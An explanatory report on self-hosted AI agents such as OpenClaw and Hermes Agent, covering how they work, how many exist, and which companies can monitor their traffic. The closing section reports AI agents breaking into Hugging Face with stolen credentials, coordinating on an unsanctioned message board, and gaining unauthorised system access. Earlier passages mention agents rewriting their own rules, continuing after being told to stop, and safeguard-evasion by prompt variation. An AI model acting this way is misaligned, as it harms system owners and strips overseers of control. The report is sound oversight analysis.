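# Self-hosted personal AI agents and who can still oversee them

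## What a self-hosted personal agent is and how it works

A self-hosted personal agent is a program that an individual installs on a machine they control and connects to a language model and to their own accounts, so it can do tasks such as answering email or changing a booking. The two best-known examples are OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, and Hermes Agent, which the New York AI lab Nous Research released in February 2026. Both are open source and free to download. The agent's owner is the person who installs it, gives it credentials and can switch it off.

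These agents have no settled name yet. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use "OpenClaw-style agents" for open programs that run in an environment the user controls, work with local files and outside services, and can be extended with third-party add-ons. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) prefers "Claw", a word he took from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and instead emphasizes that the agents run on personal hardware, are reached through chat apps, and can act on a schedule as well as on command. In both descriptions the user runs the agent, and oversight is hard because no company does. Chat apps and add-ons are typical, but a program can be a self-hosted personal agent without either.

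### The parts

The language model at the centre takes in text and returns text, so it can't open a mailbox by itself. The program around it, called the harness, sends it messages, runs the actions specified in its output and stores its memory. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are harnesses, and the owner chooses which model to connect.

An agent can use an API model or an open-weight model. People can reach an API model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, only over the internet, through its developer or a licensed cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the model outputs), and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. Many open-weight models are too big for a home computer, so owners often pay an inference host, a company that runs such models on its own servers and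 sells the output. The three arrangements are therefore an API setup, a hosted open-weight setup, and a fully local setup, in which both the agent and the model run on the owner's hardware.

The gateway is the part of the harness that is always running. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway on each machine that holds all the chat connections (WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and several more) and links every other program to the agent. By default, it accepts connections only from software on the same machine. Owners can also pair phones or other computers with it, which gives the agent access to functions such as their camera, screen recording or location.

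The agent acts through tools, which are executable programs with defined inputs. One writes a file, another sends an email, and another runs commands that the model writes for the computer's command line. A skill is an add-on for a particular task, usually a folder of written instructions and sometimes code. The same skill can lead to different actions on different days, because the harness puts the skill's text in the model's prompt, and the resulting tool calls depend on the model and everything else in that prompt. People often think a skill is a fixed workflow, which Pirch and colleagues call a misconception.

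Memory is mostly a handful of plain text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the ones OpenClaw started out with, including USER.md for facts about the owner and SOUL.md for the rules that govern the agent's behaviour. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, so an agent can rewrite its own rules. The rules enter the prompt as text and, as Pirch and colleagues point out, take effect only through the model's interpretation of them, so text that arrives later can override them.

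Finally, the agent can start work without a message from anyone. OpenClaw's initial setup creates a scheduled job named "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the job normally runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle and reports to the owner in a direct message. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, Hermes Agent can either repeat an instruction inside an existing conversation, with all its context, or run a separate job that starts a new session each time.

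### One request, machine by machine

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists only five requirements for getting started: a recent version of Node.js (the software that OpenClaw runs on), a key for Anthropic's models, a phone with WhatsApp, a machine that stays on and some comfort with the command line. Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home in an API setup, talks to it over Telegram, and has given it access to a calendar and a mailbox. The steps below follow Pirch and colleagues' general scheme, but use an example about a dentist instead of their weather report.

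1. The owner types "move my dentist appointment to next week" on a phone. Telegram's servers carry the message to the gateway on the Mac mini.
2. On the Mac mini, the gateway checks that this sender may talk to the agent and finds the conversation the message belongs to.
3. The harness, also on the Mac mini, builds a prompt out of the identity and memory files, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the chat history and the new message. If the whole is too long for the model, the harness first has the model summarise the older messages.
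4. The Mac mini sends the prompt to the model developer's data centre. The model there returns a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a calendar search for "dentist".
5. The harness parses that text and runs the tool on the Mac mini. The calendar itself sits on the calendar company's servers, so the tool queries them with the owner's credentials. The harness adds the answer (Thursday at ten) to the end of the message list.
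6. The Mac mini sends the whole list, now longer, back to the data centre, and steps 4 and 5 repeat. One pass looks up free mornings next week. Another finds the clinic's address in old mail. On the last, the model's output is an email to the clinic; the harness runs the email tool, and the mail company's servers deliver the message.
7. Once the model signals that it has finished, or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, the gateway sends a closing message through Telegram to the phone: the clinic has the request.

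The appointment hasn't moved yet, because the clinic has to answer. If the half-hourly check covers the inbox, the agent can pick up the reply and change the calendar entry without the owner doing anything. The owner may also have seen very little of the intermediate work, since how much of it appears in the chat depends on the channel and a verbosity setting.

In this setup the Mac mini carries out every action, but the model that chooses the actions runs in someone else's data centre. The name "self-hosted" is therefore slightly misleading, because it describes only the harness. In a hosted open-weight setup, the prompt in step 4 goes to an inference host instead of the model's developer. That step stays on the owner's hardware only in a fully local setup, and even then Telegram, the calendar company and the mail company each handle part of the job.

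### What it is not

A plain chatbot would have drafted the email and left the owner to send it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to tools and skills, memory that lasts between conversations, and direct access to the operating system. These features distinguish agents from chatbots well enough, but they don't set self-hosted agents apart from other agents, because companies now sell agents with much the same abilities.

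Some of those run entirely on the vendor's servers. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), an AI-generated digest of an Axios article, describes SpaceXAI's Grok Bot as an agent that works continuously on dedicated cloud computers and signs in to the user's apps from there. Here the vendor runs both the harness and the model, so it can log each step and stop every copy at once.

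The closest case is a vendor's own agent program running on the user's computer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code (for programming) or Cowork (for general tasks). In February 2026 Anthropic let people send prompts from a phone to a Claude Code session on their own machine. Within a day or so it also gave Cowork scheduled tasks, though these run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Willison noted that phone control and scheduling had been two of the main attractions of Claws. The gap in features is therefore closing, but the vendor still controls the harness. When Willison tried the phone feature, he had to approve each new action, because the Claude Code option that skips such approvals appeared to have no effect there. OpenClaw owners aren't bound by a vendor's choices, because they can edit the code, skip an update or connect a different company's model.

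Who controls the harness also determines whether most borderline cases count as self-hosted. In a January 2026 post, Steinberger described OpenClaw as software that "runs where you choose—laptop, homelab, or VPS". A VPS is a virtual server rented from a hosting company. OpenClaw on a VPS counts as self-hosted because the renter has administrative control, holds the credentials and can wipe the machine. The hosting company can still shut the server down, so "a machine they control" has to mean control of the software, not ownership of the hardware.

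OpenClaw run as a managed service isn't self-hosted, even if the code is identical, because the company installs and updates the harness and can read its memory files. In February 2026, AI.com advertised such a service, an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" for people without technical skills. (Willison thought it looked like vaporware, as visitors could only reserve a name.) Some hosting companies install OpenClaw with one click. The agent is still self-hosted if the customer then gets full administrative access, but it's a managed service if the customer gets only a chat window and a settings page.

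Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page offers the harness for free alongside subscriptions that include access to more than 300 models. An owner who takes both depends on one company for the code and the model, much as a Claude Code user does. Hermes Agent still belongs with the self-hosted agents because its MIT licence lets anyone alter and redistribute the code, and the owner can point it at another model. But these freedoms make little practical difference to an owner who never uses them.

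### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw began as a message relay, and the assistant was later built around it. Willison traced its names through the project's version history. It was Warelay, a "WhatsApp Relay" for the command line, on 24 November 2025, and CLAWDIS, a WhatsApp gateway for AI agents, on 3 December. From 19 December it was a "Personal AI Assistant", which became Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic's lawyers then objected to the name Clawd, a pun on Claude. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and was already famous when it became OpenClaw three days later.

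In mid-February Steinberger announced on his personal site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep supporting it as an open-source project. The foundation formally launched only that summer, as an American non-profit. Its independence is limited, since according to OpenClaw's launch post, OpenAI is a major donor and Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones" while he leads a team inside OpenAI. The MIT licence is probably a firmer guarantee of the project's independence, because it lets anyone unhappy with the foundation copy the code and carry on without it.

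Competitors appeared within weeks. Hermes Agent does largely what OpenClaw does, but it also writes its own skills. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the agent saves a new skill after it has worked on a problem for a long time or fixed an error and judged the task a success, and a background process archives skills unused for more than 90 days. Two Hermes Agents that start out identical will therefore develop different skills with use. By May 2026, Hermes Agent had overtaken OpenClaw in daily traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from one account to many model providers.

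Other developers thought OpenClaw was too big and too exposed. Gavriel Cohen, who created NanoClaw, found close to 400,000 lines of code when he examined OpenClaw, according to VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues*. NanoClaw's core has about 4,000. It runs each agent in a container, a walled-off environment where the agent sees only the folders the owner has chosen to share. Cohen argues that if an agent runs directly on the computer, a list of forbidden commands will always leave it a way out, whereas a container confines the damage. About a month after NanoClaw's launch, the container company Docker announced support for running it inside a stronger kind of sandbox, and contrasted it with OpenClaw, which usually runs directly on the host computer. Willison had been running OpenClaw in a Docker container since about the start of February, though, so the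 two projects differ more in their default setups than in what is possible.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The project had previously put out 106 releases in 230 days. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) counts 933 contributors. The installer now looks for what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and local models, and the owner finishes the setup by talking to the agent in a rebuilt browser app. The sandbox stays off unless the owner turns it on. OpenClaw also announced shared cloud sessions, in which several people can work with one agent or hand a task over with its context intact. Sharing makes the word "personal" less accurate, since someone giving instructions may not be the person whose credentials the agent holds.

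## How many there are and who runs them

Nobody keeps a register of self-hosted agents. Anyone can download OpenClaw or Hermes Agent without opening an account, so the projects have no customer list to count. Public estimates rest on indirect measures, none of which counts agents in use: stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, package downloads, traffic through OpenRouter, and scans for gateways that respond to anyone on the internet.

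### Stars and downloads

A GitHub star is a bookmark that also serves as a public "like". *ECLIPSE* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents, reports 387,400 stars for OpenClaw and 235,900 for Hermes Agent in late August 2026. OpenClaw had passed 390,000 by early October, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a Medium post. Some people star projects they never install, and others install without starring, so star counts can overstate or understate the number of installations. Stars also stay in place until someone removes them, so the total would barely fall even if every owner switched their agent off.

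The rate of growth is a bit more informative. Robo Rhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot* put OpenClaw at just over 370,000 stars in May and Hermes Agent at just over 114,000. By late August, Hermes Agent had roughly doubled its total, while OpenClaw had added about 5%. New interest had clearly moved to Hermes Agent, but we can't tell from this how many OpenClaw agents kept running.

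Download counts are easier to misread because npm, the registry that distributes Node.js software, counts every time a machine fetches a package. The total for OpenClaw includes owners' updates and automated test systems that reinstall it whenever a programmer changes a line of code. *ECLIPSE* reports about 2.18 million npm downloads of OpenClaw in one week and warns that these aren't unique users. A headline on the same digest site, ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), described 4.7 million downloads in a week as 4.7 million people.

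Few of the downloads counted in *ECLIPSE* were probably updates, because the count dates from August, during the long pause in releases before OpenClaw 2.0. Most were probably automated reinstalls, since two million new owners a week would have shown up in every other measure. Hermes Agent's Docker image had more than 5 million downloads by 25 August, but that figure is a running total with the same faults. Downloads can also undercount agents, because a hosting company can copy one download onto thousands of servers, and an installed agent can run for months without being downloaded again.

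### Tokens through OpenRouter

OpenRouter ranks apps by the number of tokens it handles for them. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Hermes Agent took the daily lead among open-source agents on 10 May 2026, with 224 billion tokens to OpenClaw's 186 billion, according to The Technology Express's *Hermes Agent Surpasses OpenClaw in AI Agent Usage* (2026). By 26 May the figures were 629 billion and 154 billion, according to Captain Jack Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use*.

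On 24 November OpenRouter listed 1.75 trillion tokens for Hermes Agent and 488 billion for OpenClaw. It gave no time period for these figures, but they are probably daily totals, because the same page also lists 52.9 trillion tokens for Hermes Agent, about 30 times as many, which is probably a monthly total. If so, Hermes Agent has about three and a half times OpenClaw's traffic. OpenClaw's traffic has roughly tripled since late May, even though public discussion of it had died down.

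The missing labels have already caused confusion. In mid-May, Robo Rhythms reported an "all-time" total of 9.17 trillion tokens for OpenClaw. Two weeks later, Captain Jack Smith found 6.25 trillion in OpenRouter's view of popular apps. A running total can't shrink, so at least one of these numbers must cover a shorter period.

The ranking covers only public apps that opt in to tracking, and only the requests they send through OpenRouter. It leaves out OpenClaw use that runs through a direct connection to Anthropic, a ChatGPT subscription or a fully local setup. Claude Code normally connects straight to Anthropic, so most of its traffic is missing from the ranking, yet it still appears with 1.86 trillion tokens, close to Hermes Agent's total. If Hermes Agent owners are more likely than OpenClaw owners to use OpenRouter, the ranking exaggerates Hermes Agent's lead.

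Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of people. Because each step of a task resends the whole conversation, one long job can use more tokens than weeks of short questions. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* mentions users' complaints that Hermes Agent needs more tokens, which would raise its rank even if it had no more owners. Agents also use tokens when nobody is asking them anything. If each half-hourly check sends 20,000 tokens, an idle agent uses almost a million a day, and OpenClaw's 488 billion would correspond to about 500,000 agents. At ten million tokens a day each, the same traffic would come from fewer than 50,000. Both assumptions are reasonable, and OpenRouter's totals don't show which is closer.

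### Scans of the internet

Scanning companies send requests to addresses across the internet and look for replies typical of a particular program. This comes closest to counting agents directly, but it finds only those exposed to the public internet. It misses agents with OpenClaw's default, local-only settings and most agents whose owners reach them through a private network or an encrypted tunnel. The published counts cover OpenClaw under its various names but not Hermes Agent.

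Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. In February the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning (*How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*). On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026) reported the company's new total of more than 135,000 and noted that lower counts had come out the same day (*135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). AI Insight Log then publicised a "watchboard" that listed 250,586 (*250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*). fanweixiao gives 605,904, apparently for the same board at a later date (*OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*).

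Other counts don't fit the explosive growth these numbers suggest when read in that order. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 in Censys's data on 31 March. For about the same time, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives two very different totals for May from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The security company Bitsight published an early count by its researcher João Cruz and has since kept a live table, *Openclaw Products Global Footprint*, whose country shares imply the totals below. Cruz describes how the early count worked in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.

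| Date (2026) | Scanner or list | Exposed instances | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Match on two page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | over 30,000 | Running total of daily scans, default port only |
| February, first day of scanning | SecurityScorecard | over 40,000 | Own scans |
| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard, via Constantinescu | over 135,000 | Own scans, continuing |
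| Undated | Watchboard, via AI Insight Log | 250,586 | Public list |
| 31 March | Censys data, via CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Software fingerprint, recently checked hosts |
| May | Shodan, via Cyera | over 65,000 | Search engine total |
| May | ZoomEye, via Cyera | over 180,000 | Search engine total |
| 10 June | Bitsight | about 95,800 | Continuous scanning |
| 30 July | Bitsight | about 70,200 | Continuous scanning |
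| Undated, later | Watchboard, via fanweixiao | 605,904 | Public list |

Much of the spread in these counts probably comes from mixing snapshots with running totals. Cruz scanned the whole internet once a day for thirteen days and counted every distinct instance seen, including those that had already gone offline. People were trying OpenClaw on rented servers and then deleting the servers, so a running total keeps growing even if the number online stays flat. The watchboard gave an activity status for each entry, which suggests that at least the earlier version kept some inactive ones. ZoomEye has often kept machines in its index long after they stopped responding, which could explain much of its lead over Shodan.

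SecurityScorecard's count of exposed gateways rose from 40,000 to 135,000 in a day or so. An unfinished scan or a total that was still accumulating seems a more likely explanation than adoption, to which the company's vice-president Jeremy Turner attributed the growth. Adoption would have had to add 95,000 exposed gateways in that time, three times as many as Cruz found in thirteen days.

Scanners also differ in what they detect. Censys searched in January for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before, and Cruz was already seeing instances under the new name, so the search probably missed the newest ones. Cruz's daily scans missed anyone who had moved the gateway off its usual port.

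Counting internet addresses doesn't give the number of agents either. SecurityScorecard's first 40,214 instances were on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Several agents may share a server, or a scanner may count one agent twice. If an owner rebuilds a rented server and gets a new address, a running total counts one agent as two. Some instances are decoys, such as one that a researcher quoted by Cruz set up on OpenClaw's port, which received its first probes within minutes. Scanners can't tell a good decoy from a real agent, and neither Censys nor Cruz describes filtering decoys out.

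Counts can therefore be compared over time only when they come from the same scanner. The 53% fall that CyberDesserts reported between February and the end of March compares a SecurityScorecard figure with a later Censys one. Censys's numbers nearly tripled between January and March, though the search terms had changed. Shodan's total also rose, from 24,478 servers, reported earlier in Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga*, to over 65,000 in May. The first clear fall is in Bitsight's table, where the count dropped by about 27% between 10 June and 30 July.

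That timing fits *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which found that more than half of the skills listed in OpenClaw's public registry in June had appeared within a two-month span. By the end of the study, both new listings and work on OpenClaw's code were falling from their spring peaks. Rising token traffic doesn't contradict this, because fewer agents may each be doing more. Owners may also have hidden their gateways without switching them off.

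### The owners

Scans locate servers, not people. At the end of July, Bitsight placed 30% of exposed instances in China, 29% in the United States and 8% in Singapore. Seven weeks earlier China's share had been 38%. CyberDesserts found about half of the March total on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the watchboard's later figures put 57% in China. Singapore's share almost certainly reflects its data centres more than its population, and some of the servers there may belong to owners in other countries. (A map of OpenClaw's supposed spread that circulated in January was even less use. Cruz's team found that it showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.)

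Demand in China is real, though the country's exact share is uncertain. CyberDesserts cites March press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters, and of local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidising companies that build on OpenClaw.

Most exposed instances seem to run on rented servers. Of those that Bitsight could assign to an industry in July, 95% belonged to technology companies, a category that includes hosting firms, whose customers use their addresses. Cruz also found that cloud servers were the most common setup and noted that a basic one costs about $5. But home routers normally block incoming connections, so scans rarely find a Mac mini running at home. Cruz had the impression from online discussion that many people bought one especially for OpenClaw, so the real split between home and cloud could be very different from what scans show.

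There is less evidence about owners' technical skill. Steinberger warned early on that "most non-techies should not install this". Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe non-technical people as a growing part of the user base but did not measure this. The installation events and hosting companies' one-click installs also suggest that more non-technical people are using OpenClaw. Some owners later give up the maintenance. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts about OpenClaw, quotes someone who "switched from self-hosting openclaw to managed hosting and my weekends came back". Such moves reduce the number of self-hosted agents but not the number of OpenClaw users.

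Most information about what owners use their agents for comes from anecdotes and marketing. Censys lists possible connections to email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery, but doesn't show how common they are. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* includes a post in which someone complains that OpenClaw sends a Telegram message after every scheduled run, even when the script has found nothing. Cyera collects business examples such as IT support and customer service for online shops, some of them from Tencent's cloud division, which sells the servers. So "personal" agents also do company work, but no count shows how often.

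### How many are running

The scans give a minimum for the number of running agents. Censys's data in March and Bitsight's in July each put the number of exposed OpenClaw instances between 60,000 and 75,000, and tens of thousands should remain after removing duplicates and decoys. The total must be higher, because the default settings hide the gateway and the scans don't cover Hermes Agent.

The total depends on the share of owners who expose their gateway, which nobody has measured. 70,000 exposed instances would imply 140,000 OpenClaw agents if half of owners expose theirs, or 3.5 million if one in fifty does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, says that OpenClaw reached "hundreds of thousands of active deployments" within weeks of mass adoption in late 2025. The date looks wrong, since Censys saw only about 1,000 exposed instances until the last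 week of January, but the size is a sensible guess for 2026. Some of these deployments are active only in the sense that they are still running, since a forgotten agent on a rented server still responds to scans and can keep running its half-hourly checks for as long as someone pays the bills. The evidence supports a minimum of tens of thousands of running agents but no maximum.

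## Who can see what a self-hosted agent does

A forgotten agent that still runs checks every half hour sends a prompt to its model each time. In an API setup, the prompt goes to the model's developer, whose software may screen it long after the owner has stopped looking. This screening is usage monitoring, in which a company other than the owner inspects requests and outputs to detect misuse or malfunction. The term doesn't cover owners reading their own agent's logs or chat platforms storing messages only to deliver them.

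Agents can be monitored to different degrees. A company may receive the text and discard it immediately, run automatic checks on each request, keep requests for a month to compare them, or let staff read those its software flags. Only a fully local setup avoids all of this.

| Party | API setup | Hosted open-weight setup | Fully local setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every prompt and output, including the tool results that the harness sends back | Nothing, unless it also hosts the model | Nothing |
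| Router, if there is one | The same text in transit, plus account and usage records | The same | Not involved |
| Inference host | Not involved, though a licensed cloud company may hold the logs | Every prompt and output | Not involved |
| Harness maintainer | OpenClaw: version and system details once a day. Hermes Agent: nothing, unless the owner uses Nous Research's services | The same | The same |
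| Chat platform | Messages between owner and agent, readable or encrypted | The same | The same, if the owner uses one |
| Owner | Transcripts, memory files and actions on the machine | The same | The same, plus the model server's own records |

In a hosted open-weight setup, Meta does not see what a Llama model does on another company's servers. But some developers of open-weight models also sell access to their own models. Nous Research's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* lists z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the suppliers that work with Hermes Agent. An owner who connects directly to one of these companies sends it every prompt.

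The chat platform sees the same messages in all three setups. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, a local model keeps prompts on the machine, but chat messages still pass through the platform's servers. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages end to end, while Telegram can read chats with bots. In the dentist example, Telegram would have the request and the closing message but none of the steps in between.

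The owner has the fullest record, because OpenClaw stores sessions and transcripts on the machine that runs the gateway. If that machine is a rented server, the record is on the hosting company's disks. The mail and calendar companies also see what the agent does in the owner's accounts, whichever model it uses.

### What the model companies keep

OpenAI logs all API use by default to look for abuse. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of prohibited use. With OpenAI's approval, customers can get zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or responses once it has answered. These customers must make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Even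 then, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review.

Anthropic's retention terms depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the company's most capable models, currently the Fable and Mythos versions from 5 to 5.2, and requires their prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days. If an owner reaches one of these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company holds the retained data. The terms for other models are less clear. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, but in *How long do you store my organization's data?* it promises only to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. An owner should probably assume 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

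Under zero retention, Anthropic still runs real-time classifiers on all traffic and OpenAI's systems still evaluate each interaction individually, but the companies can't compare requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A check on any single request could easily miss the pattern. Anthropic also argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests.

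The two companies have disagreed about whether this justifies storing customers' text. Anthropic began to require retention with Fable 5 in June 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a way to look for patterns without holding the data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls this system Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys, and software compares related requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of risk. Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, with alerts that go to the customer's own staff.

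Both systems are designed for large organisations. Someone with a Mac mini and an ordinary API key is unlikely to qualify, so the standard terms apply and the developer holds more of that person's text than of a big bank's.

Some owners connect a consumer subscription instead of an API key, and OpenClaw 2.0's installer looks for such a subscription. Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention on consumer plans. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it also trains new models on data from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user has left the training setting on, but it doesn't train on API prompts by default.

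### Routers and inference hosts

OpenRouter doesn't store prompts or responses unless the owner opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps activity logs and won't delete them on request. Any further monitoring depends on the hosts, the companies OpenRouter passes requests to, and their policies vary. If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes the host stores prompts and trains on them.

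A provider may keep some prompts even when an owner requests zero retention. Google may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag them. If an owner requests zero retention on Google models through OpenRouter but doesn't say how to treat this exception, OpenRouter allows the exception on all but enterprise accounts. By contrast, the inference host Venice promises in its guide for Hermes Agent owners never to store or log prompts.

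These policies mostly cover what a host stores, which is a poor indication of whether it monitors for misuse. A host could keep every prompt to train its next model without ever checking for misuse, or it could screen each request as it arrives and keep nothing. An owner who picks a host for its privacy terms may not know what kind of screening, if any, the host does.

### What the harness makers receive

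By default, OpenClaw contacts its foundation once a day to check for a newer version. The request contains the OpenClaw version, the operating system, the Node.js version and the processor type, and the project says it never includes prompts, model names or credentials. According to OpenClaw's technical notes, the server adds an approximate location, down to the city, and keeps the record for three months. The project's shorter FAQ answer doesn't mention the location. Owners can turn the check off.

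A second set of statistics, which is off unless the owner enables it, covers the chat platforms, model suppliers and plugins the owner has configured. Separately, according to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, owners logged in to ClawHub, the project's skill registry, report the name and version of each skill they install. The foundation can learn from this which skills are popular, but not what any agent did with them.

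The daily requests don't include an identifier for the installation, so the foundation can't follow one agent from day to day, and counting agents is harder. OpenClaw has written code for a daily count that would store only totals, but says it isn't switched on yet.

According to Nous Research's FAQ, Hermes Agent collects no usage data and sends prompts only to the supplier that the owner chooses. But the company recommends in the same FAQ that newcomers use its own subscription service, Nous Portal, which makes Nous Research the supplier. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Nous Research can collect prompts, outputs and records of tool use, and train on them unless the owner turns on Privacy Mode. If the owner connects accounts through the company's service, Nous Research and its contractors also store the access credentials and logs of what the agent did. Nous Research excludes content from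 Google accounts from general model training.

A newcomer who follows the recommended setup lets the maker of the harness see nearly everything, although the harness itself reports nothing. The policy also lists Hermes Agent among the services it covers, which seems to conflict with the FAQ. Most likely, the FAQ describes the program and the policy describes what happens when the program uses the company's servers.

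### What a developer can infer from API traffic

The developer in an API setup sees a lot, because the prompts include the memory files and the results of earlier actions. For the dentist appointment, the developer would receive calendar entries, an old email with the clinic's address and the full text of the new one. It could probably also tell that the harness is OpenClaw, because the prompt includes files such as SOUL.md.

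The model's developer doesn't see the machine the agent runs on. Anthropic's tools for the command line, text editing, browsing and computer control, for example, all run in the customer's environment, so Anthropic receives only the model's commands and whatever text the harness returns. If the agent writes a script that runs every night and never calls the model, the developer sees the script once but doesn't see any of its runs.

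The owner's intent is also hard to infer. A search of a mailbox for bank statements looks much the same whether the owner asked for it, a thief controls the agent, or the agent followed instructions in an email. Anthropic notes that theft of customers' credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But abnormal behaviour is hard to define for one person's agent, which may book a flight in the morning and reorganise a photo library at night.

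Finally, the developer doesn't know the outcome. "Email sent" in a tool result doesn't show that the clinic read the message or changed the appointment. The developer also can't check the tool result independently, because it comes from the harness.

Agents are in one respect easier to monitor than people who type questions into a chatbot, because each step resends the conversation and a single request therefore often contains the history of a whole task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop. If the order to stop and the later actions are in the same conversation, a check on a single request could in principle detect this. The check would miss earlier steps that the harness had replaced with a summary, and anything the agent did in a separate session.

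### Does self-hosting add harm?

A simple argument against self-hosting goes like this: self-hosting removes monitoring, monitoring prevents harm, and so self-hosting adds harm.

The first premise is false for API setups. An owner who connects OpenClaw to Claude with an API key sends Anthropic much the same text as Anthropic's own agent would, although Anthropic no longer controls the harness. The premise is true for fully local setups, and in hosted open-weight setups it depends on the host.

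*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) helps show how much oversight is lost when a model runs locally. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model in use and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. But the ratings are based on four big vendors, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in their coverage. The ratings also hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. In a fully local setup, the owner is both operator and user, so there is no separate company to cooperate.

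The second premise has some support. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company banned the accounts over the next ten days and notified the affected organisations. Monitoring probably limited the damage, but the attackers had already succeeded in a small number of cases.

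The evidence from 2026 is less specific. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but doesn't say how many attempts it stopped or how many innocent customers it flagged. It sells models, so it has an interest in making its safeguards look effective. Anthropic's decision to require retention is somewhat better evidence that it believes its safeguards work, because the requirement made the models difficult to use for many customers in regulated industries. Nobody knows how much harm a ban prevents, because a banned user may switch to another model.

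AI companies have also reported incidents with their own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The test was supposed to be highly isolated, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), and OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for it. The independent evaluator METR later found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

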